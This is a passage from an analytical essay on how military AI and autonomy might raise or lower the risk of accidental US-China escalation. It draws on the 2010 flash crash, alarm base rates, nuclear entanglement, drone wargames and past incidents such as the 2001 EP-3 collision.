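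A planted flaw is useful only while it stays secret, so an attacker would probably save it for a war it had already decided to fight. Johnson also acknowledges that AI can help defenders find weaknesses in their own networks, and officers who know about spoofing may trust their screens less. These points make a tampering scare unlikely outside a crisis. In a crisis, though, both sides search their networks harder and are more likely to find old intrusions, and a program planted for spying can look much like one planted for sabotage.

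### The flash crash as a model for a "flash war"

Two automated systems can also cause trouble together when each works as designed. The usual example is the stock market crash of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost nearly 10 percent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The two federal agencies that regulate these markets explained the crash in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

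On a day when prices were already falling, a large trader used a program to sell E-minis, futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 stock index. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The buyers included high-frequency trading firms, which use programs to buy and sell within milliseconds and try not to hold anything for long. Their programs soon began selling the contracts to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the regulators' description of a "hot potato" effect, in which the same contracts passed rapidly back and forth.

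This passing around raised the trading volume, and the first program responded by selling faster. But the extra volume didn't mean more people wanted to own the contracts. The program sold about 35,000 of them in thirteen minutes, and the price dropped about 3 percent between 2:41 and 2:44 alone. No firm could have tested for this beforehand, because competitors keep their programs secret.

An automatic safeguard helped end the fall. The exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover when trading resumed. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the regulators thought the pause had worked well.

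A military version might begin with American drones that automatically jam any radar tracking them. Chinese air-defense software might respond to jamming by switching on more radars and preparing missiles. The drones would jam the new radars, and the software would treat the stronger jamming as a sign of attack. Within seconds, a missile battery could be ready to fire because of a routine patrol. Johnson worries most about missile defense, anti-satellite weapons and cyberspace, where reactions are fastest.

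Scharre has called such a spiral a "flash war," including in an interview with 80,000 Hours. His main point is that no authority can order American and Chinese weapons to pause together, the way a stock exchange can halt everyone's trading at once. Each military could build a pause into its own weapons, but it would have to worry that the other side's weapons would keep firing.

One weakness of the comparison is that the causes of the crash are disputed. Scharre recounts that in 2015 the Justice Department charged a London trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market, and a senior regulator held him partly responsible for the crash. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and had traded much as they had on the previous three days. It points to a large, brief imbalance between investors who wanted to sell and those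 who wanted to buy. Automation probably sped up and worsened a fall that had other causes. The crash is therefore better evidence that machines could speed up a crisis than that they could start one.

Most weapons also work more slowly than trading programs and with less autonomy. Trading firms let their programs make thousands of deals without human approval, while armed forces usually want a person to approve an attack. A warship takes hours to reach a new position, and shots exchanged over one reef don't commit either country to a war. The exceptions are defenses that have to react in seconds, such as the Phalanx gun, and warships carry these into disputed waters.

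### Less time to decide

Even if people still decide whether to fire, faster weapons may leave them less time to do so. Speed can also create what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make another less safe. If China automates part of its air defense to react faster, American commanders may feel they have to automate too, even if both sides would prefer slower systems with more human control. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) quotes Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Some Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. American writers call a similar idea "hyperwar".

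An officer who nominally supervises such a system may have only a few seconds to accept or reject a recommendation and no way to check the data behind it. Under those conditions, the officer will probably accept. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that human supervision then becomes rubber-stamping. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, warns that leaders higher up may feel compelled to authorize a response before they understand what has happened.

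A shortage of time also gives governments a reason to automate decisions. Johnson, like Horowitz, expects more automation from nuclear states that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, and he counts China among them. A leader who expects to have no time to give an order might have a machine give it, which would make it much harder to stop a false alarm from leading to an attack.

But AI could also give leaders more time. Suppose a missile takes ten minutes to arrive and analysts need seven to identify it, which leaves three minutes for a decision. AI doesn't change the flight time, but if software identifies the missile in one minute, the leader has nine. The effect on escalation depends on how the military uses the extra six minutes. It could use them to check the warning and call the other capital, or it could plan to fire back six minutes sooner. Fear of losing weapons on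 the ground pushes commanders toward firing sooner.

### What an alarm is worth

A commander with little time will depend heavily on alarms, but even a very accurate system can produce alarms that are nearly all false when attacks are rare. A classifier might catch 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flag only 0.1 percent of harmless radar tracks. If it examines 1,000 tracks a day, it will still raise about one false alarm a day.

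How far to trust an alarm depends on how common attacks are. In peacetime, perhaps one track in a million is an attack. In a severe crisis, it might be one in 1,000. The same software then produces these results:

| For every million tracks | Peacetime | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1 | 1,000 |
| Alarms from attacks | 0.99 | 990 |
| Alarms from harmless tracks | about 1,000 | 999 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 2 |

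If *p* is the share of tracks that are attacks, the chance that an alarm is real is 0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*)).

At 1,000 tracks a day, the peacetime commander hears a false alarm almost daily and a real one less than once in two and a half years. He soon learns to assume that alarms are false, and he is nearly always right. In the crisis, about half the alarms are real, but they look the same as the peacetime ones, so the same habit would lead him to ignore real attacks. If the manufacturer tells him the system is "99 percent accurate", he may think an alarm is 99 percent likely to be real, when that figure is only the share of attacks the system catches.

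To interpret the alarm, he has to know how likely an attack was before it sounded, which depends mostly on what the other government intends. Suppose he believes that China is preparing to strike, but Beijing is planning no attack and the true chance of one before the alarm is still one in a million. He will think an attack is as likely as not when the odds against it are about 1,000 to 1. Because he was already suspicious, he finds the false alarm more convincing, and it then seems to confirm his suspicion.

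In the standoff, each fleet loses a tenth of its ships if it fires first and half if it fires second. A commander who cares only about his ships should fire once he thinks the chance of an attack is above 20 percent, because waiting would then lose him more than a tenth of the fleet on average. After an alarm in peacetime, the chance of an attack is far below that level, but after an alarm in a crisis it is well above it. A real commander would also weigh the harm of starting a war, so he should demand much stronger evidence before firing. Even so, an alarm creates more pressure to shoot in a crisis than in peacetime, although the software has not changed.

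The crisis figure may also overstate how reliable the alarms are. Jamming, extra patrols and diverted airliners would produce tracks unlike those in the training data. If that raised the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 1 percent, only about one crisis alarm in eleven would be real.

Officers normally check one sensor against another, which catches some false alarms. If a second, equally accurate sensor makes unrelated mistakes, two alarms have about an even chance of being real in peacetime and are almost certainly real in the crisis. Officers can also use common sense, as Petrov did in 1983 when he judged that a real American attack would involve more than five missiles. But two sensors that use the same classifier may make the same mistake, and a second check takes time. The number of objects a system tracks also matters. After American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in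 2003, a Pentagon advisory panel noted that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very rare failures could kill people.

Some governments may prefer false alarms to missed attacks. Johnson writes that China worries its early-warning systems could miss a disarming American strike and has made reducing this risk a priority. More sensitive software would help, but it would also cause more false alarms, as happened at NORAD in 2023.

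### Doubt over who gave the order

When a drone opens fire, the other government has to guess whether anyone meant it to. The capital or a local commander may have ordered the attack, or the drone may have malfunctioned or followed its programming in a situation nobody foresaw. A government might respond with force to an attack ordered by the capital and with a protest to a malfunction, but the two can look identical to the crew of a damaged ship. According to CNAS, autonomy makes the behavior of a rival's forces harder to interpret because even a system that works properly may do something no person intended.

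Autonomy can also make fighting harder to stop. Designers let drones continue a mission without a radio link so that jamming won't defeat them, but a drone that has lost contact can't receive a ceasefire order. If it attacks an hour after two presidents have agreed to stop, one of them has to persuade the other that the attack was not a trick. Horowitz and Scharre compare this risk to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after their governments had made peace, because the news traveled slowly.

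Long before AI, governments had to ask whether a rival's captain was following orders, as Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge. Doubt about whether an action was ordered can also help calm a crisis. If both governments want to avoid a fight, they can blame a software fault without much embarrassment to either, and an uncrewed vehicle leaves no captured or dead crew to add to the pressure. In 2016, China seized an American underwater drone, and the dispute ended within days when China returned it.

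Blaming a malfunction is less convincing once a government has done it too often. Leaders may take more risks with drones because no crew is at stake, and may count on blaming the software if something goes wrong. If Washington suspected Beijing of doing this, it would have reason to disbelieve a truthful report of a malfunction. Autonomy would then do the most harm between governments that already distrust each other.

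### How a conventional attack could look nuclear

The gravest version of the argument concerns nuclear war. Many of the radars, satellites and communication networks that guide conventional forces also serve nuclear forces, so an attack meant to weaken conventional forces can look like an attack on nuclear ones. Scholars call this overlap entanglement. Carnegie Endowment's *Entanglement*, in which Russian and Chinese teams examined the problem, also uses the word for missiles that can carry either kind of warhead and for nuclear and conventional forces that share bases.

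Barry Posen developed the basic idea in his 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation*. He argued that a conventional campaign could damage an enemy's nuclear forces, or its ability to control them, even if the attacker did not intend to. In a 2017 article, Caitlin Talmadge asked whether such damage in a conventional war with the United States could push China to use nuclear weapons. Atlantic Council (2021) lists both works among the most important on the subject, along with a 2018 article by James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment.

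In a hypothetical war over Taiwan, Chinese missiles threaten American aircraft carriers, so American commanders bomb the radars and command posts that guide the missiles. Some of these also warn Beijing of nuclear attack or carry orders to its nuclear units. Chinese leaders now see less of the battlefield and can't tell whether Washington is trying to protect its carriers or to blind China before a nuclear strike.

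Acton's 2018 article *Escalation through Entanglement* describes several ways this could lead to nuclear use. Leaders who fear losing their weapons may want to use them first, a problem known as crisis instability. They may also mistake the loss of their sensors for the start of a nuclear attack, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". Acton also describes a "damage-limitation window", the time in which a country can still blunt an enemy's nuclear attack. If strikes on its sensors and command posts are closing that window, the country may feel pressure to act while it can. China could create the same pressures in Washington by attacking American early-warning satellites.

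Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, gave several reasons why the danger was growing. Conventional and cyber weapons were getting better at reaching command systems. The United States had come to rely more on equipment with both nuclear and conventional uses and had cut back on spares to save money. The American, Chinese and Russian militaries were also planning to attack each other's command systems in a conventional war. Acton thought China was considering a policy of launching its missiles on warning of an attack, which would make the loss of its warning sensors even more alarming.

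These dangers already exist without AI, and Johnson expects AI mainly to strengthen them. Target-selection software might rank a Chinese command post highly because of its role in the conventional war. If China keeps the post's nuclear role secret, the software's data won't include it, and a hurried officer may not know about it either. Cyberattacks that use AI could add to the risk because, according to Johnson, Chinese analysts consider an intrusion into nuclear command systems highly escalatory even if the intruder only wants to spy.

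In the Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa doubt that entanglement is so dangerous. They point out that countries have attacked systems with both nuclear and conventional uses without causing a nuclear war. They also suggest that entanglement may prevent attacks, because leaders may decide that hitting such a system is too risky. In a later case that supports their view, Ukrainian drones struck nuclear-capable bombers at Russian air bases in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

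But Russia had no reason to think that Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, was about to launch a nuclear first strike. China, whose arsenal is smaller, could reasonably fear one from the United States. Entanglement also deters only an attacker who knows about it. The American commander in the example might have spared the command post if he had known what else it did. According to Johnson, Chinese strategists strongly trust their country's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and many believe that it will keep a conventional war from turning nuclear. He worries that this confidence will make them slower to notice when either side has misread the other.

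### Why competition may lower testing standards

These failures are more likely if a military tests its software poorly before using it. Scharre thinks competition could weaken testing, though he rejects the phrase "AI arms race". In 2021 he argued that the term applies only when military spending grows unusually fast, often by more than 10 percent a year. The Pentagon was then spending about $5 billion a year on AI research, or 0.7 percent of its budget.

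That part of his argument looks dated now that the Pentagon has requested roughly $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group for fiscal year 2027. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025) cites an estimate that worldwide military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023. The worldwide figure for 2022 is lower than the American figure for 2020, so the estimates don't count the same things. Governments can't count AI as they count missiles, which makes it easier for each to overestimate the other's progress.

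Scharre describes a "race to the bottom" on safety that can happen whatever the size of the budgets. Suppose American officials hear that China will field a new drone swarm next year. They can't see how thoroughly the PLA has tested it, and they fear being without an equivalent if war comes, so they shorten their own tests to catch up. Chinese officials see the American system arrive early and shorten theirs. Both militaries would rather spend another year testing, but neither trusts the other to do the same.

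Schedule pressure can cut safety testing short even without a race. The developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow problem called vortex ring state but, under pressure to stay on schedule, ran 33. In April 2000, the same problem caused a crash that killed 19 Marines. The Osprey's engineers knew what to test for, but engineers working with machine learning may not know which unfamiliar conditions will cause a failure. A 2019 RAND study found the Pentagon's methods "nowhere close" to ensuring that its AI was safe.

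Leaders in both countries are asking for speed. Trump has promised to do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI, and Hegseth has said that moving too slowly is the greater risk. Qi (2026), a scholar at Peking University, writes that Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization" of the PLA. A CNAS commentary (2023) adds that Beijing's haste has led to disasters before. Neither side finds the other's assurances convincing. CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022) reports that retired Chinese officers described the Pentagon's AI ethics principles as a bad-faith way of avoiding limits on autonomous weapons.

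According to Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline*, India, too, deployed its Akashteer air-defense system in 2024 before it had finished writing the procedures for using it.

Militaries do, however, have strong reasons to field reliable weapons, as Scharre accepts. An unreliable weapon can kill its own crew or lose a battle, and officers who depend on it will complain. Military equipment often has to pass tougher tests than civilian equipment, and the Pentagon is known for buying slowly. But a slow program can still rush one stage, as when the F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight. Armed forces also accept accidents that a civilian business would not. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to combat, nearly a third of all deaths in the armed forces.

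Reliability tests can show whether a drone finds and hits its target, but they can't easily show how a Chinese captain would interpret the drone's approach, or whether the target also serves China's nuclear forces. Pentagon testers could approve a weapon that does exactly what its operators want and still alarms Beijing. Decision-support systems get even less scrutiny because the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons does not cover them, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*. A commander has good reason to reject software that often gives him bad targets, but he may never learn that Beijing considered one of the good targets part of its nuclear deterrent.

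## The case that leaders, not accidents, decide whether a crisis grows

A faulty weapon can fire the first shot, but leaders in the two capitals decide whether to send a fleet to sea or order a second wave of missiles. Some scholars think leaders escalate because they want something from a war, not because a machine or a pilot made a mistake. On this view, leaders can treat an accident as an attack, or they can accept an explanation and argue about compensation. AI may change how often they face that choice and how much they know when they make it, but it has much less effect on what they want.

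### Wars that began by accident are hard to find

In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey examined wars since 1700 and concluded that none was accidental. Governments often failed to foresee how long or bloody a war would be, but they had meant to fight.

The political scientist Dan Reiter tested a narrower idea in a 1995 article, *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*. In most stories of accidental war, an incident convinces one side that an attack is coming, so it strikes first. Political scientists call this a preemptive war. According to the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, Reiter counted only three in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. Preventive wars, which are aimed at threats that might arise later, are common, at least judging by the reasons attackers give.

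None of the three preemptive wars began with a malfunction, and in each case leaders had days or weeks to think. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia a month after the assassination in Sarajevo. China's leaders warned Washington and argued among themselves before sending troops into Korea. Israel's cabinet debated for weeks after Egypt moved its army into the Sinai in 1967. Some scholars don't consider even that war preemptive.

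But the list is less reassuring for the United States and China than for most pairs of countries, because it includes the Korean War, the only war they have fought against each other.

The best candidate for an accidental war is the one between Japan and China that began in 1937. On the night of July 7, Japanese troops on exercise near the Marco Polo Bridge, outside Beijing, heard shots and found one of their soldiers missing. He came back unharmed, but the two sides had begun to fight. Local commanders agreed on a truce within days. Tokyo then sent reinforcements, Chiang Kai-shek moved divisions north, and by August the two countries were in a full-scale war that lasted eight years.

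This case is consistent with Blainey's argument, since both governments chose to send more troops after their officers had stopped the shooting. Yet without those shots they might not have gone to war that summer. Leaders may decide whether to fight, but an accident determines when they have to choose, and the timing can matter a great deal if they are already close to war.

### What AI could offer leaders who want to avoid war

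Leaders usually want to keep their options open in a crisis, especially over nuclear weapons, so Horowitz finds it odd that many warnings about military AI assume governments will act against their own interests. A president who lets software decide when to retaliate can no longer choose to wait. Generals also like to control their most destructive weapons, so they have reason to keep people in charge of them and to train those people to question the software.

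AI may also threaten nuclear forces less than some Chinese writers fear. To destroy a truck-mounted missile launcher, an attacker has to find it, send its position to an aircraft or missile battery and hit it before it drives away. Software mainly speeds up the search. To disarm China, an attacker would have to do this for many launchers at nearly the same moment, while Chinese crews tried to hide them. Horowitz points out that tracking submarines would take so many sensors that better batteries and smaller electronics would matter as well as better algorithms. If China's nuclear forces can survive an attack, its leaders have less reason to fire early after an accident.

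Better surveillance could even prevent some miscalculations. A drone that watches a port for a week can show that the ships are loading for an exercise rather than an invasion. It can also make a surprise attack harder, because the attacker knows someone is watching. The American defense analysts Thomas Mahnken, Travis Sharp and Grace Kim call this "deterrence by detection".

All this depends on officers trusting the software about as much as it deserves. Horowitz describes three periods in people's trust of a new technology. They first trust it too much, then, after some failures, too little, even as it improves. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance. He compares the middle period to the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones that already worked. An officer in that period might ignore software that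 correctly identifies a warning as false, so AI can fail to calm a crisis even when it works.

Horowitz doesn't think the optimists have settled the debate, since there is still so little experience to judge by. He thinks some autocratic governments might give up human control more readily, because autocrats often distrust their own officers and a machine can't refuse an order or join a coup. That could apply to China, where Xi has repeatedly purged senior commanders, although a leader so anxious about control might distrust the machine too.

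### Losing a drone and losing a crew

If leaders decide whether a crisis grows, their reasons for retaliating matter. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet with two men aboard, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The presence of a crew may explain the difference, but we can't know how Russia would have responded if the second aircraft had also been a drone.

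In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) used wargames to get around this problem. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team played the planning staff at an American air operations center and had 30 minutes to advise a senior commander on how to respond.

The scenario involved two invented countries: Dakastan, an American ally, and Katunia, its hostile neighbor. Katunian forces shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. The rest of the scenario was identical.

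All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and two of them also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended strikes. One agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams instead proposed steps such as a protest at the United Nations, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force near the border.

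The players who lost a crew used angrier language, but Lin-Greenberg found that most discussion on all the teams was about the future. They wanted to prevent another shootdown without starting a war, and they worried about looking weak. Even the teams that recommended strikes limited them. On one team, an Army officer wanted to hit a whole company of missile sites, but the team settled on one site.

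Seven teams is a small sample, but all three teams told of a dead crew recommended strikes, and the other four did not. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, there was only a 1 in 35 chance of that split. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose among five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses for a drone than for a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. So officers seem to treat an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious even if nobody dies.

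The players were all on the American side, and no Katunian team responded to their moves. They were also advising a commander, whereas a president in a real crisis would have to think about voters and allies. But when Iran shot down a $130 million Navy drone in June 2019, Donald Trump reacted much as the drone teams had. He stressed that nobody had been aboard, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

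A larger problem for the AI debate is that the games tested how people respond when they lose a drone, not when a drone attacks them. In the invented encounter near the reef, an automatic gun killed two Chinese sailors. Like the teams that lost a crew, the Chinese government would have to answer for dead servicemen, and it might not care that no American had fired the gun.

### American and Chinese encounters since 2001

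The collision near Hainan on April 1, 2001, had most of the elements of an accidental-war scenario. A U.S. Navy EP-3 surveillance plane with 24 people aboard was flying about 70 miles from the island when two Chinese fighters intercepted it. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) assesses that one of the pilots, Wang Wei, misjudged a close pass apparently meant to impress or intimidate the Americans. His jet hit the EP-3 and crashed, killing him. The American plane fell 5,000 to 8,000 feet before its pilot regained control and made an emergency landing at a Chinese naval airfield on Hainan.

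China now held the crew and a plane full of intelligence equipment. It blamed the Americans for the collision and wanted them to stop their surveillance flights, which Washington regarded as legal.

Early contact between the two governments went badly. In ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), an oral history, State Department official Darryl Johnson recalls that the American ambassador waited almost 12 hours for a meeting at the foreign ministry. Johnson later heard that most of China's senior leaders had been out of town planting trees for Arbor Day. The foreign ministry then promised access to the crew, but the military on Hainan delayed it. When President Jiang Zemin left for Latin America a few days later, the talks nearly stopped.

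None of this led to fighting, because neither government wanted a fight. Secretary of State Colin Powell insisted from the start that the collision was an accident and that China had not tried to bring down the plane. According to the Congressional Research Service, Jiang and his diplomats stayed in charge, and senior PLA officers did not go beyond their statements in public. On April 11, the American ambassador signed a letter that said the United States was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for the landing without verbal clearance, but did not accept blame for the collision. China released the crew the next day, and American surveillance flights resumed in May. By August, the two sides were arguing about China's bill of roughly $1 million, for which the Pentagon offered $34,567.

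The EP-3 crisis is good evidence that leaders decide whether a crisis grows. The two governments had poor contact and little trust, since American bombs had hit China's embassy in Belgrade only two years earlier, but they still settled it. The crew's survival was luck, though, and Johnson calls it a miracle. If all 24 had died, President George W. Bush would have faced much more pressure to retaliate. Even that might not have led to war. When North Korea shot down an American surveillance plane in 1969, killing 31 Americans, Richard Nixon sent a large force toward Korea but did not order a strike.

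The confrontation over the USNS Impeccable in March 2009 was deliberate. The unarmed ship, which had a civilian crew, was towing a sonar array about 75 miles south of Hainan. According to CSIS, it was probably surveying the waters around a base for China's ballistic-missile submarines. The dispute was therefore partly about the safety of Chinese nuclear forces, and partly about whether China could keep foreign military ships out of waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast.

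Five Chinese vessels surrounded the ship on March 8. Men on a fishing trawler tried to snag the sonar array with grappling hooks, and the Americans sprayed a trawler with water. In the Pentagon's account, published by Fox News, the Chinese crew stripped to their underwear and continued to within 25 feet. The American captain agreed to leave, but two trawlers stopped in his path and he had to make an emergency stop to avoid hitting them. *US-Chinese Anti-Submarine Cat and Mouse Game in South China Sea* (Kristensen, 2009) cites reports of half a dozen other incidents involving American surveillance ships in the same week.

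American officials weren't sure whether President Hu Jintao was testing the new Obama administration. They sent a destroyer to escort the Impeccable when it went back to work, and also met China's foreign minister, who was already due in Washington. On March 20, Chinese state media reported that the military was ready to end the standoff. CSIS concludes that Beijing backed down for the moment because Washington had shown it was willing to escalate. The foreign minister's visit may also have helped. But a month later, Chinese trawlers harassed another American surveillance ship in the Yellow Sea.

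The stakes were lower in December 2016, when a Chinese navy crew took an American underwater drone from the sea northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines as the USNS Bowditch was about to pick it up. *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Incident in South China* (2016), reprinted in Small Wars Journal, describes the drone as unclassified and used to gather data such as water temperature and salinity. The Pentagon called the seizure unlawful and asked for the drone back. Two days later the governments had agreed on its return, and President-elect Trump wrote on Twitter that China should keep it.

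A Chinese ship handed the drone over on December 19, four days after the seizure. China's foreign ministry said this showed that the two militaries had "quite smooth communication channels", according to Lincoln Daily News' *China returns underwater drone, U.S. condemns 'unlawful' seizure*. The lack of a crew to release or secret equipment to argue about also helped. The case fits the wargames well, although the seizure was peaceful and China could easily undo it.

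Encounters in the air then became far more common, by the American count. In October 2023, the Pentagon reported that Chinese pilots had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the whole decade before. They had flown too close, approached too fast or released flares in an aircraft's path. That month, a Chinese fighter came within 10 feet of an American B-52 bomber at night. China says the American flights themselves cause the danger. The stakes were much the same as in 2001, since China wanted the flights near its coast to stop and the United States wanted to keep flying them.

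No aircraft collided in those two years, partly because crews on both sides avoided it. American officials said that risky intercepts became much rarer after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. Such a quick change suggests that Chinese commanders could increase or reduce the pressure when their leaders wanted. That partly supports the case for political control. But even when leaders order a pilot to fly closer, he still has to judge the last 10 feet himself, and Wang Wei misjudged them.

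On August 11, 2025, a Chinese destroyer and a Chinese coast guard ship collided while chasing a Philippine coast guard vessel near Scarborough Shoal, a reef that China and the Philippines both claim. The collision crushed the bow of the Chinese coast guard ship. If the destroyer had hit the Philippine vessel instead, the Philippines might have asked the United States for help. The Philippine crew offered medical help, and Chinese officials blamed the Philippines without publicly acknowledging the collision. Two days later, an American destroyer sailed near the shoal. China said its forces had driven the ship away, the US Navy denied it, and the dispute did not escalate.

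That October, a helicopter and a fighter jet from the American aircraft carrier Nimitz crashed within half an hour in the South China Sea. All five people aboard survived. Because Chinese forces operate in those waters, the two losses could have looked like enemy action. Trump suggested bad fuel might be the cause, and Beijing offered humanitarian help. He and Xi were due to meet in South Korea four days later, so neither had much reason to look for a hostile explanation.

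A more dangerous encounter came in December 2025, when Japan said Chinese carrier-based fighters had aimed their radars at Japanese jets near Okinawa. Pilots can use such radar to search for other aircraft or prepare to fire on them. The two governments were already in a dispute over Taiwan, and each accused the other of dangerous conduct. Neither side fired. American forces were not involved, but the United States is bound by treaty to defend Japan.

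### How little a clean record proves

Incidents between the two countries could still be dangerous even though none of these encounters has led to war. Suppose there have been 200 of them, slightly more than in the Pentagon's two-year count, and each had the same chance *p* of causing a war. The chance of getting through all 200 without one would be (1 − *p*)^200, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1.5 percent. Statisticians call this value of *p* the 95 percent upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of incidents, here 3/200, gives a quick approximation.

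If each of another 200 incidents carried a 1.5 percent risk of war, the probability of at least one war would be about 95 percent. The true risk could be far lower. The table shows the results for different risks.

| Chance that one incident leads to war | Chance of no war in 200 incidents | Chance of at least one war in the next 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 5% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 37% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 18% |
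| 0.01% | 98% | 2% |

Two hundred incidents without a war make the top row unlikely, but they barely help distinguish between the bottom two. Most people would find an 18 percent chance of war between nuclear powers intolerable and might accept 2 percent, yet this record is only 1.2 times as likely in the safer world. Lowering the upper bound on the risk per incident to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 incidents without a war, or about 33 years at 90 incidents a year, roughly the pace in the Pentagon's count.

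The calculation assumes that the incidents are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the next, and that all carry the same risk. Neither is quite true. A few squadrons following the same orders may have made many of the intercepts, so 200 incidents may provide no more evidence than 20 unrelated ones. The upper bound would then be about 14 percent. Governments also learn from incidents. They may set safer rules after a collision, or decide that they can't back down twice.

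The assumption of equal risk is the weaker of the two. Suppose 195 of the incidents happened in calm periods and five happened while both sides feared war. Even if all five ended peacefully, they would rule out only a risk above about 45 percent per incident at the same level of confidence, so the record provides almost no evidence about the situation that worries people most.

### Tense periods and cheap drones

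Most of the encounters since 2001 happened in fairly calm periods. After studying the Impeccable case, CSIS judged that such incidents are less likely to lead to conflict than more serious crises. During a blockade of Taiwan, commanders on both sides might think they would lose a fleet by waiting an hour, a risk nobody faced off Hainan in 2001 or 2009.

Tension also makes mistakes more likely. In January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American troops in Iraq, an Iranian air-defense crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a threat and shot it down, killing 176 people. Washington and Tehran were both already trying to end the confrontation, so the disaster did not restart it. If the crew had shot down an American military plane that night, restraint would have been much harder.

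Leaders can also commit themselves before an incident. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. President Kennedy didn't retaliate, but Lin-Greenberg cites minutes in which Kennedy said that if the Soviets fired on more planes, the United States should attack the missile sites. A government that sets automatic weapons to respond to certain threats makes a similar decision in advance, and the software may carry it out before anyone can reconsider.

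Crews in the older encounters usually had some time to think. The EP-3's pilot put his plane on autopilot so that a sudden turn wouldn't alarm the fighters, and the Impeccable's captain chose to leave. Designers might program an uncrewed boat to be just as cautious, but they would have to foresee the situation.

Drones might still make each incident less dangerous, as the wargames suggest. But leaders may then take more risks and have more incidents, a problem Lin-Greenberg calls a "moral hazard" in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025). The other side may also be quicker to shoot at a drone than at a crewed aircraft. In 2025, NATO countries typically tried to shoot down Russian drones that entered their airspace, but when three Russian fighters entered Estonia's, NATO pilots intercepted them without firing. Lin-Greenberg found the same tendency in another wargame.

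Whether drones make war less likely depends on whether they reduce the risk per encounter by more than they increase the number of encounters. If 20 crewed encounters a year each carried a 0.1 percent risk of war, the yearly risk would be about 2 percent. If drones cut the risk per encounter to a fifth but led to ten times as many encounters, the yearly risk would rise to about 4 percent. With three times as many encounters, it would be about 1.2 percent.

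People may also stop tolerating drone losses if they become frequent. One of the teams that lost a Predator threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again, and Lin-Greenberg expects states with small drone fleets to lose patience sooner. The 2023 balloon showed that an incident can cause political controversy even when the aircraft has no crew.

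## Why Washington and Beijing disagree about crisis communication

Since 1998, the United States and China have set up several channels for finding out what the other side meant when something goes wrong at sea, so that leaders can avoid a fight. American officials think these channels matter most when relations are at their worst, which is when China usually stops answering. Chinese officials think the danger comes from American ships and planes near their coast, and that safer procedures mainly make it easier for the Americans to keep operating there.

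### The channels and what each one asks for

The two governments announced a secure telephone line between their presidents in April 1998, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders*, an article by two American specialists on China (Freeman and McFarland 2026). In February 2008, after years of talks, the two defense ministries agreed on the Defense Telephone Link, the hotline that Austin tried to use after the balloon shootdown. Those talks gained momentum when President George W. Bush raised the matter with Hu Jintao, according to Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*.

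To arrange a call, the Office of the Secretary of Defense or the Foreign Affairs Office of China's defense ministry sends the other a written proposal that names both callers, gives the reason and suggests a time. An annex on crisis calls, published by the USC US-China Institute, asks for 48 hours' notice of an ordinary call but allows a request without notice in a crisis. The other side should accept or refuse in writing within 24 hours. If the two officials can't agree on a time, either side may propose someone of lower rank. The call should preferably take place within 48 hours of the request.

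The annex describes all this as voluntary, so a ministry that promptly refuses in writing has complied. Beijing may therefore have followed the rules when it refused Austin's call in February 2023, although Washington had understood the line to be for exactly that kind of event.

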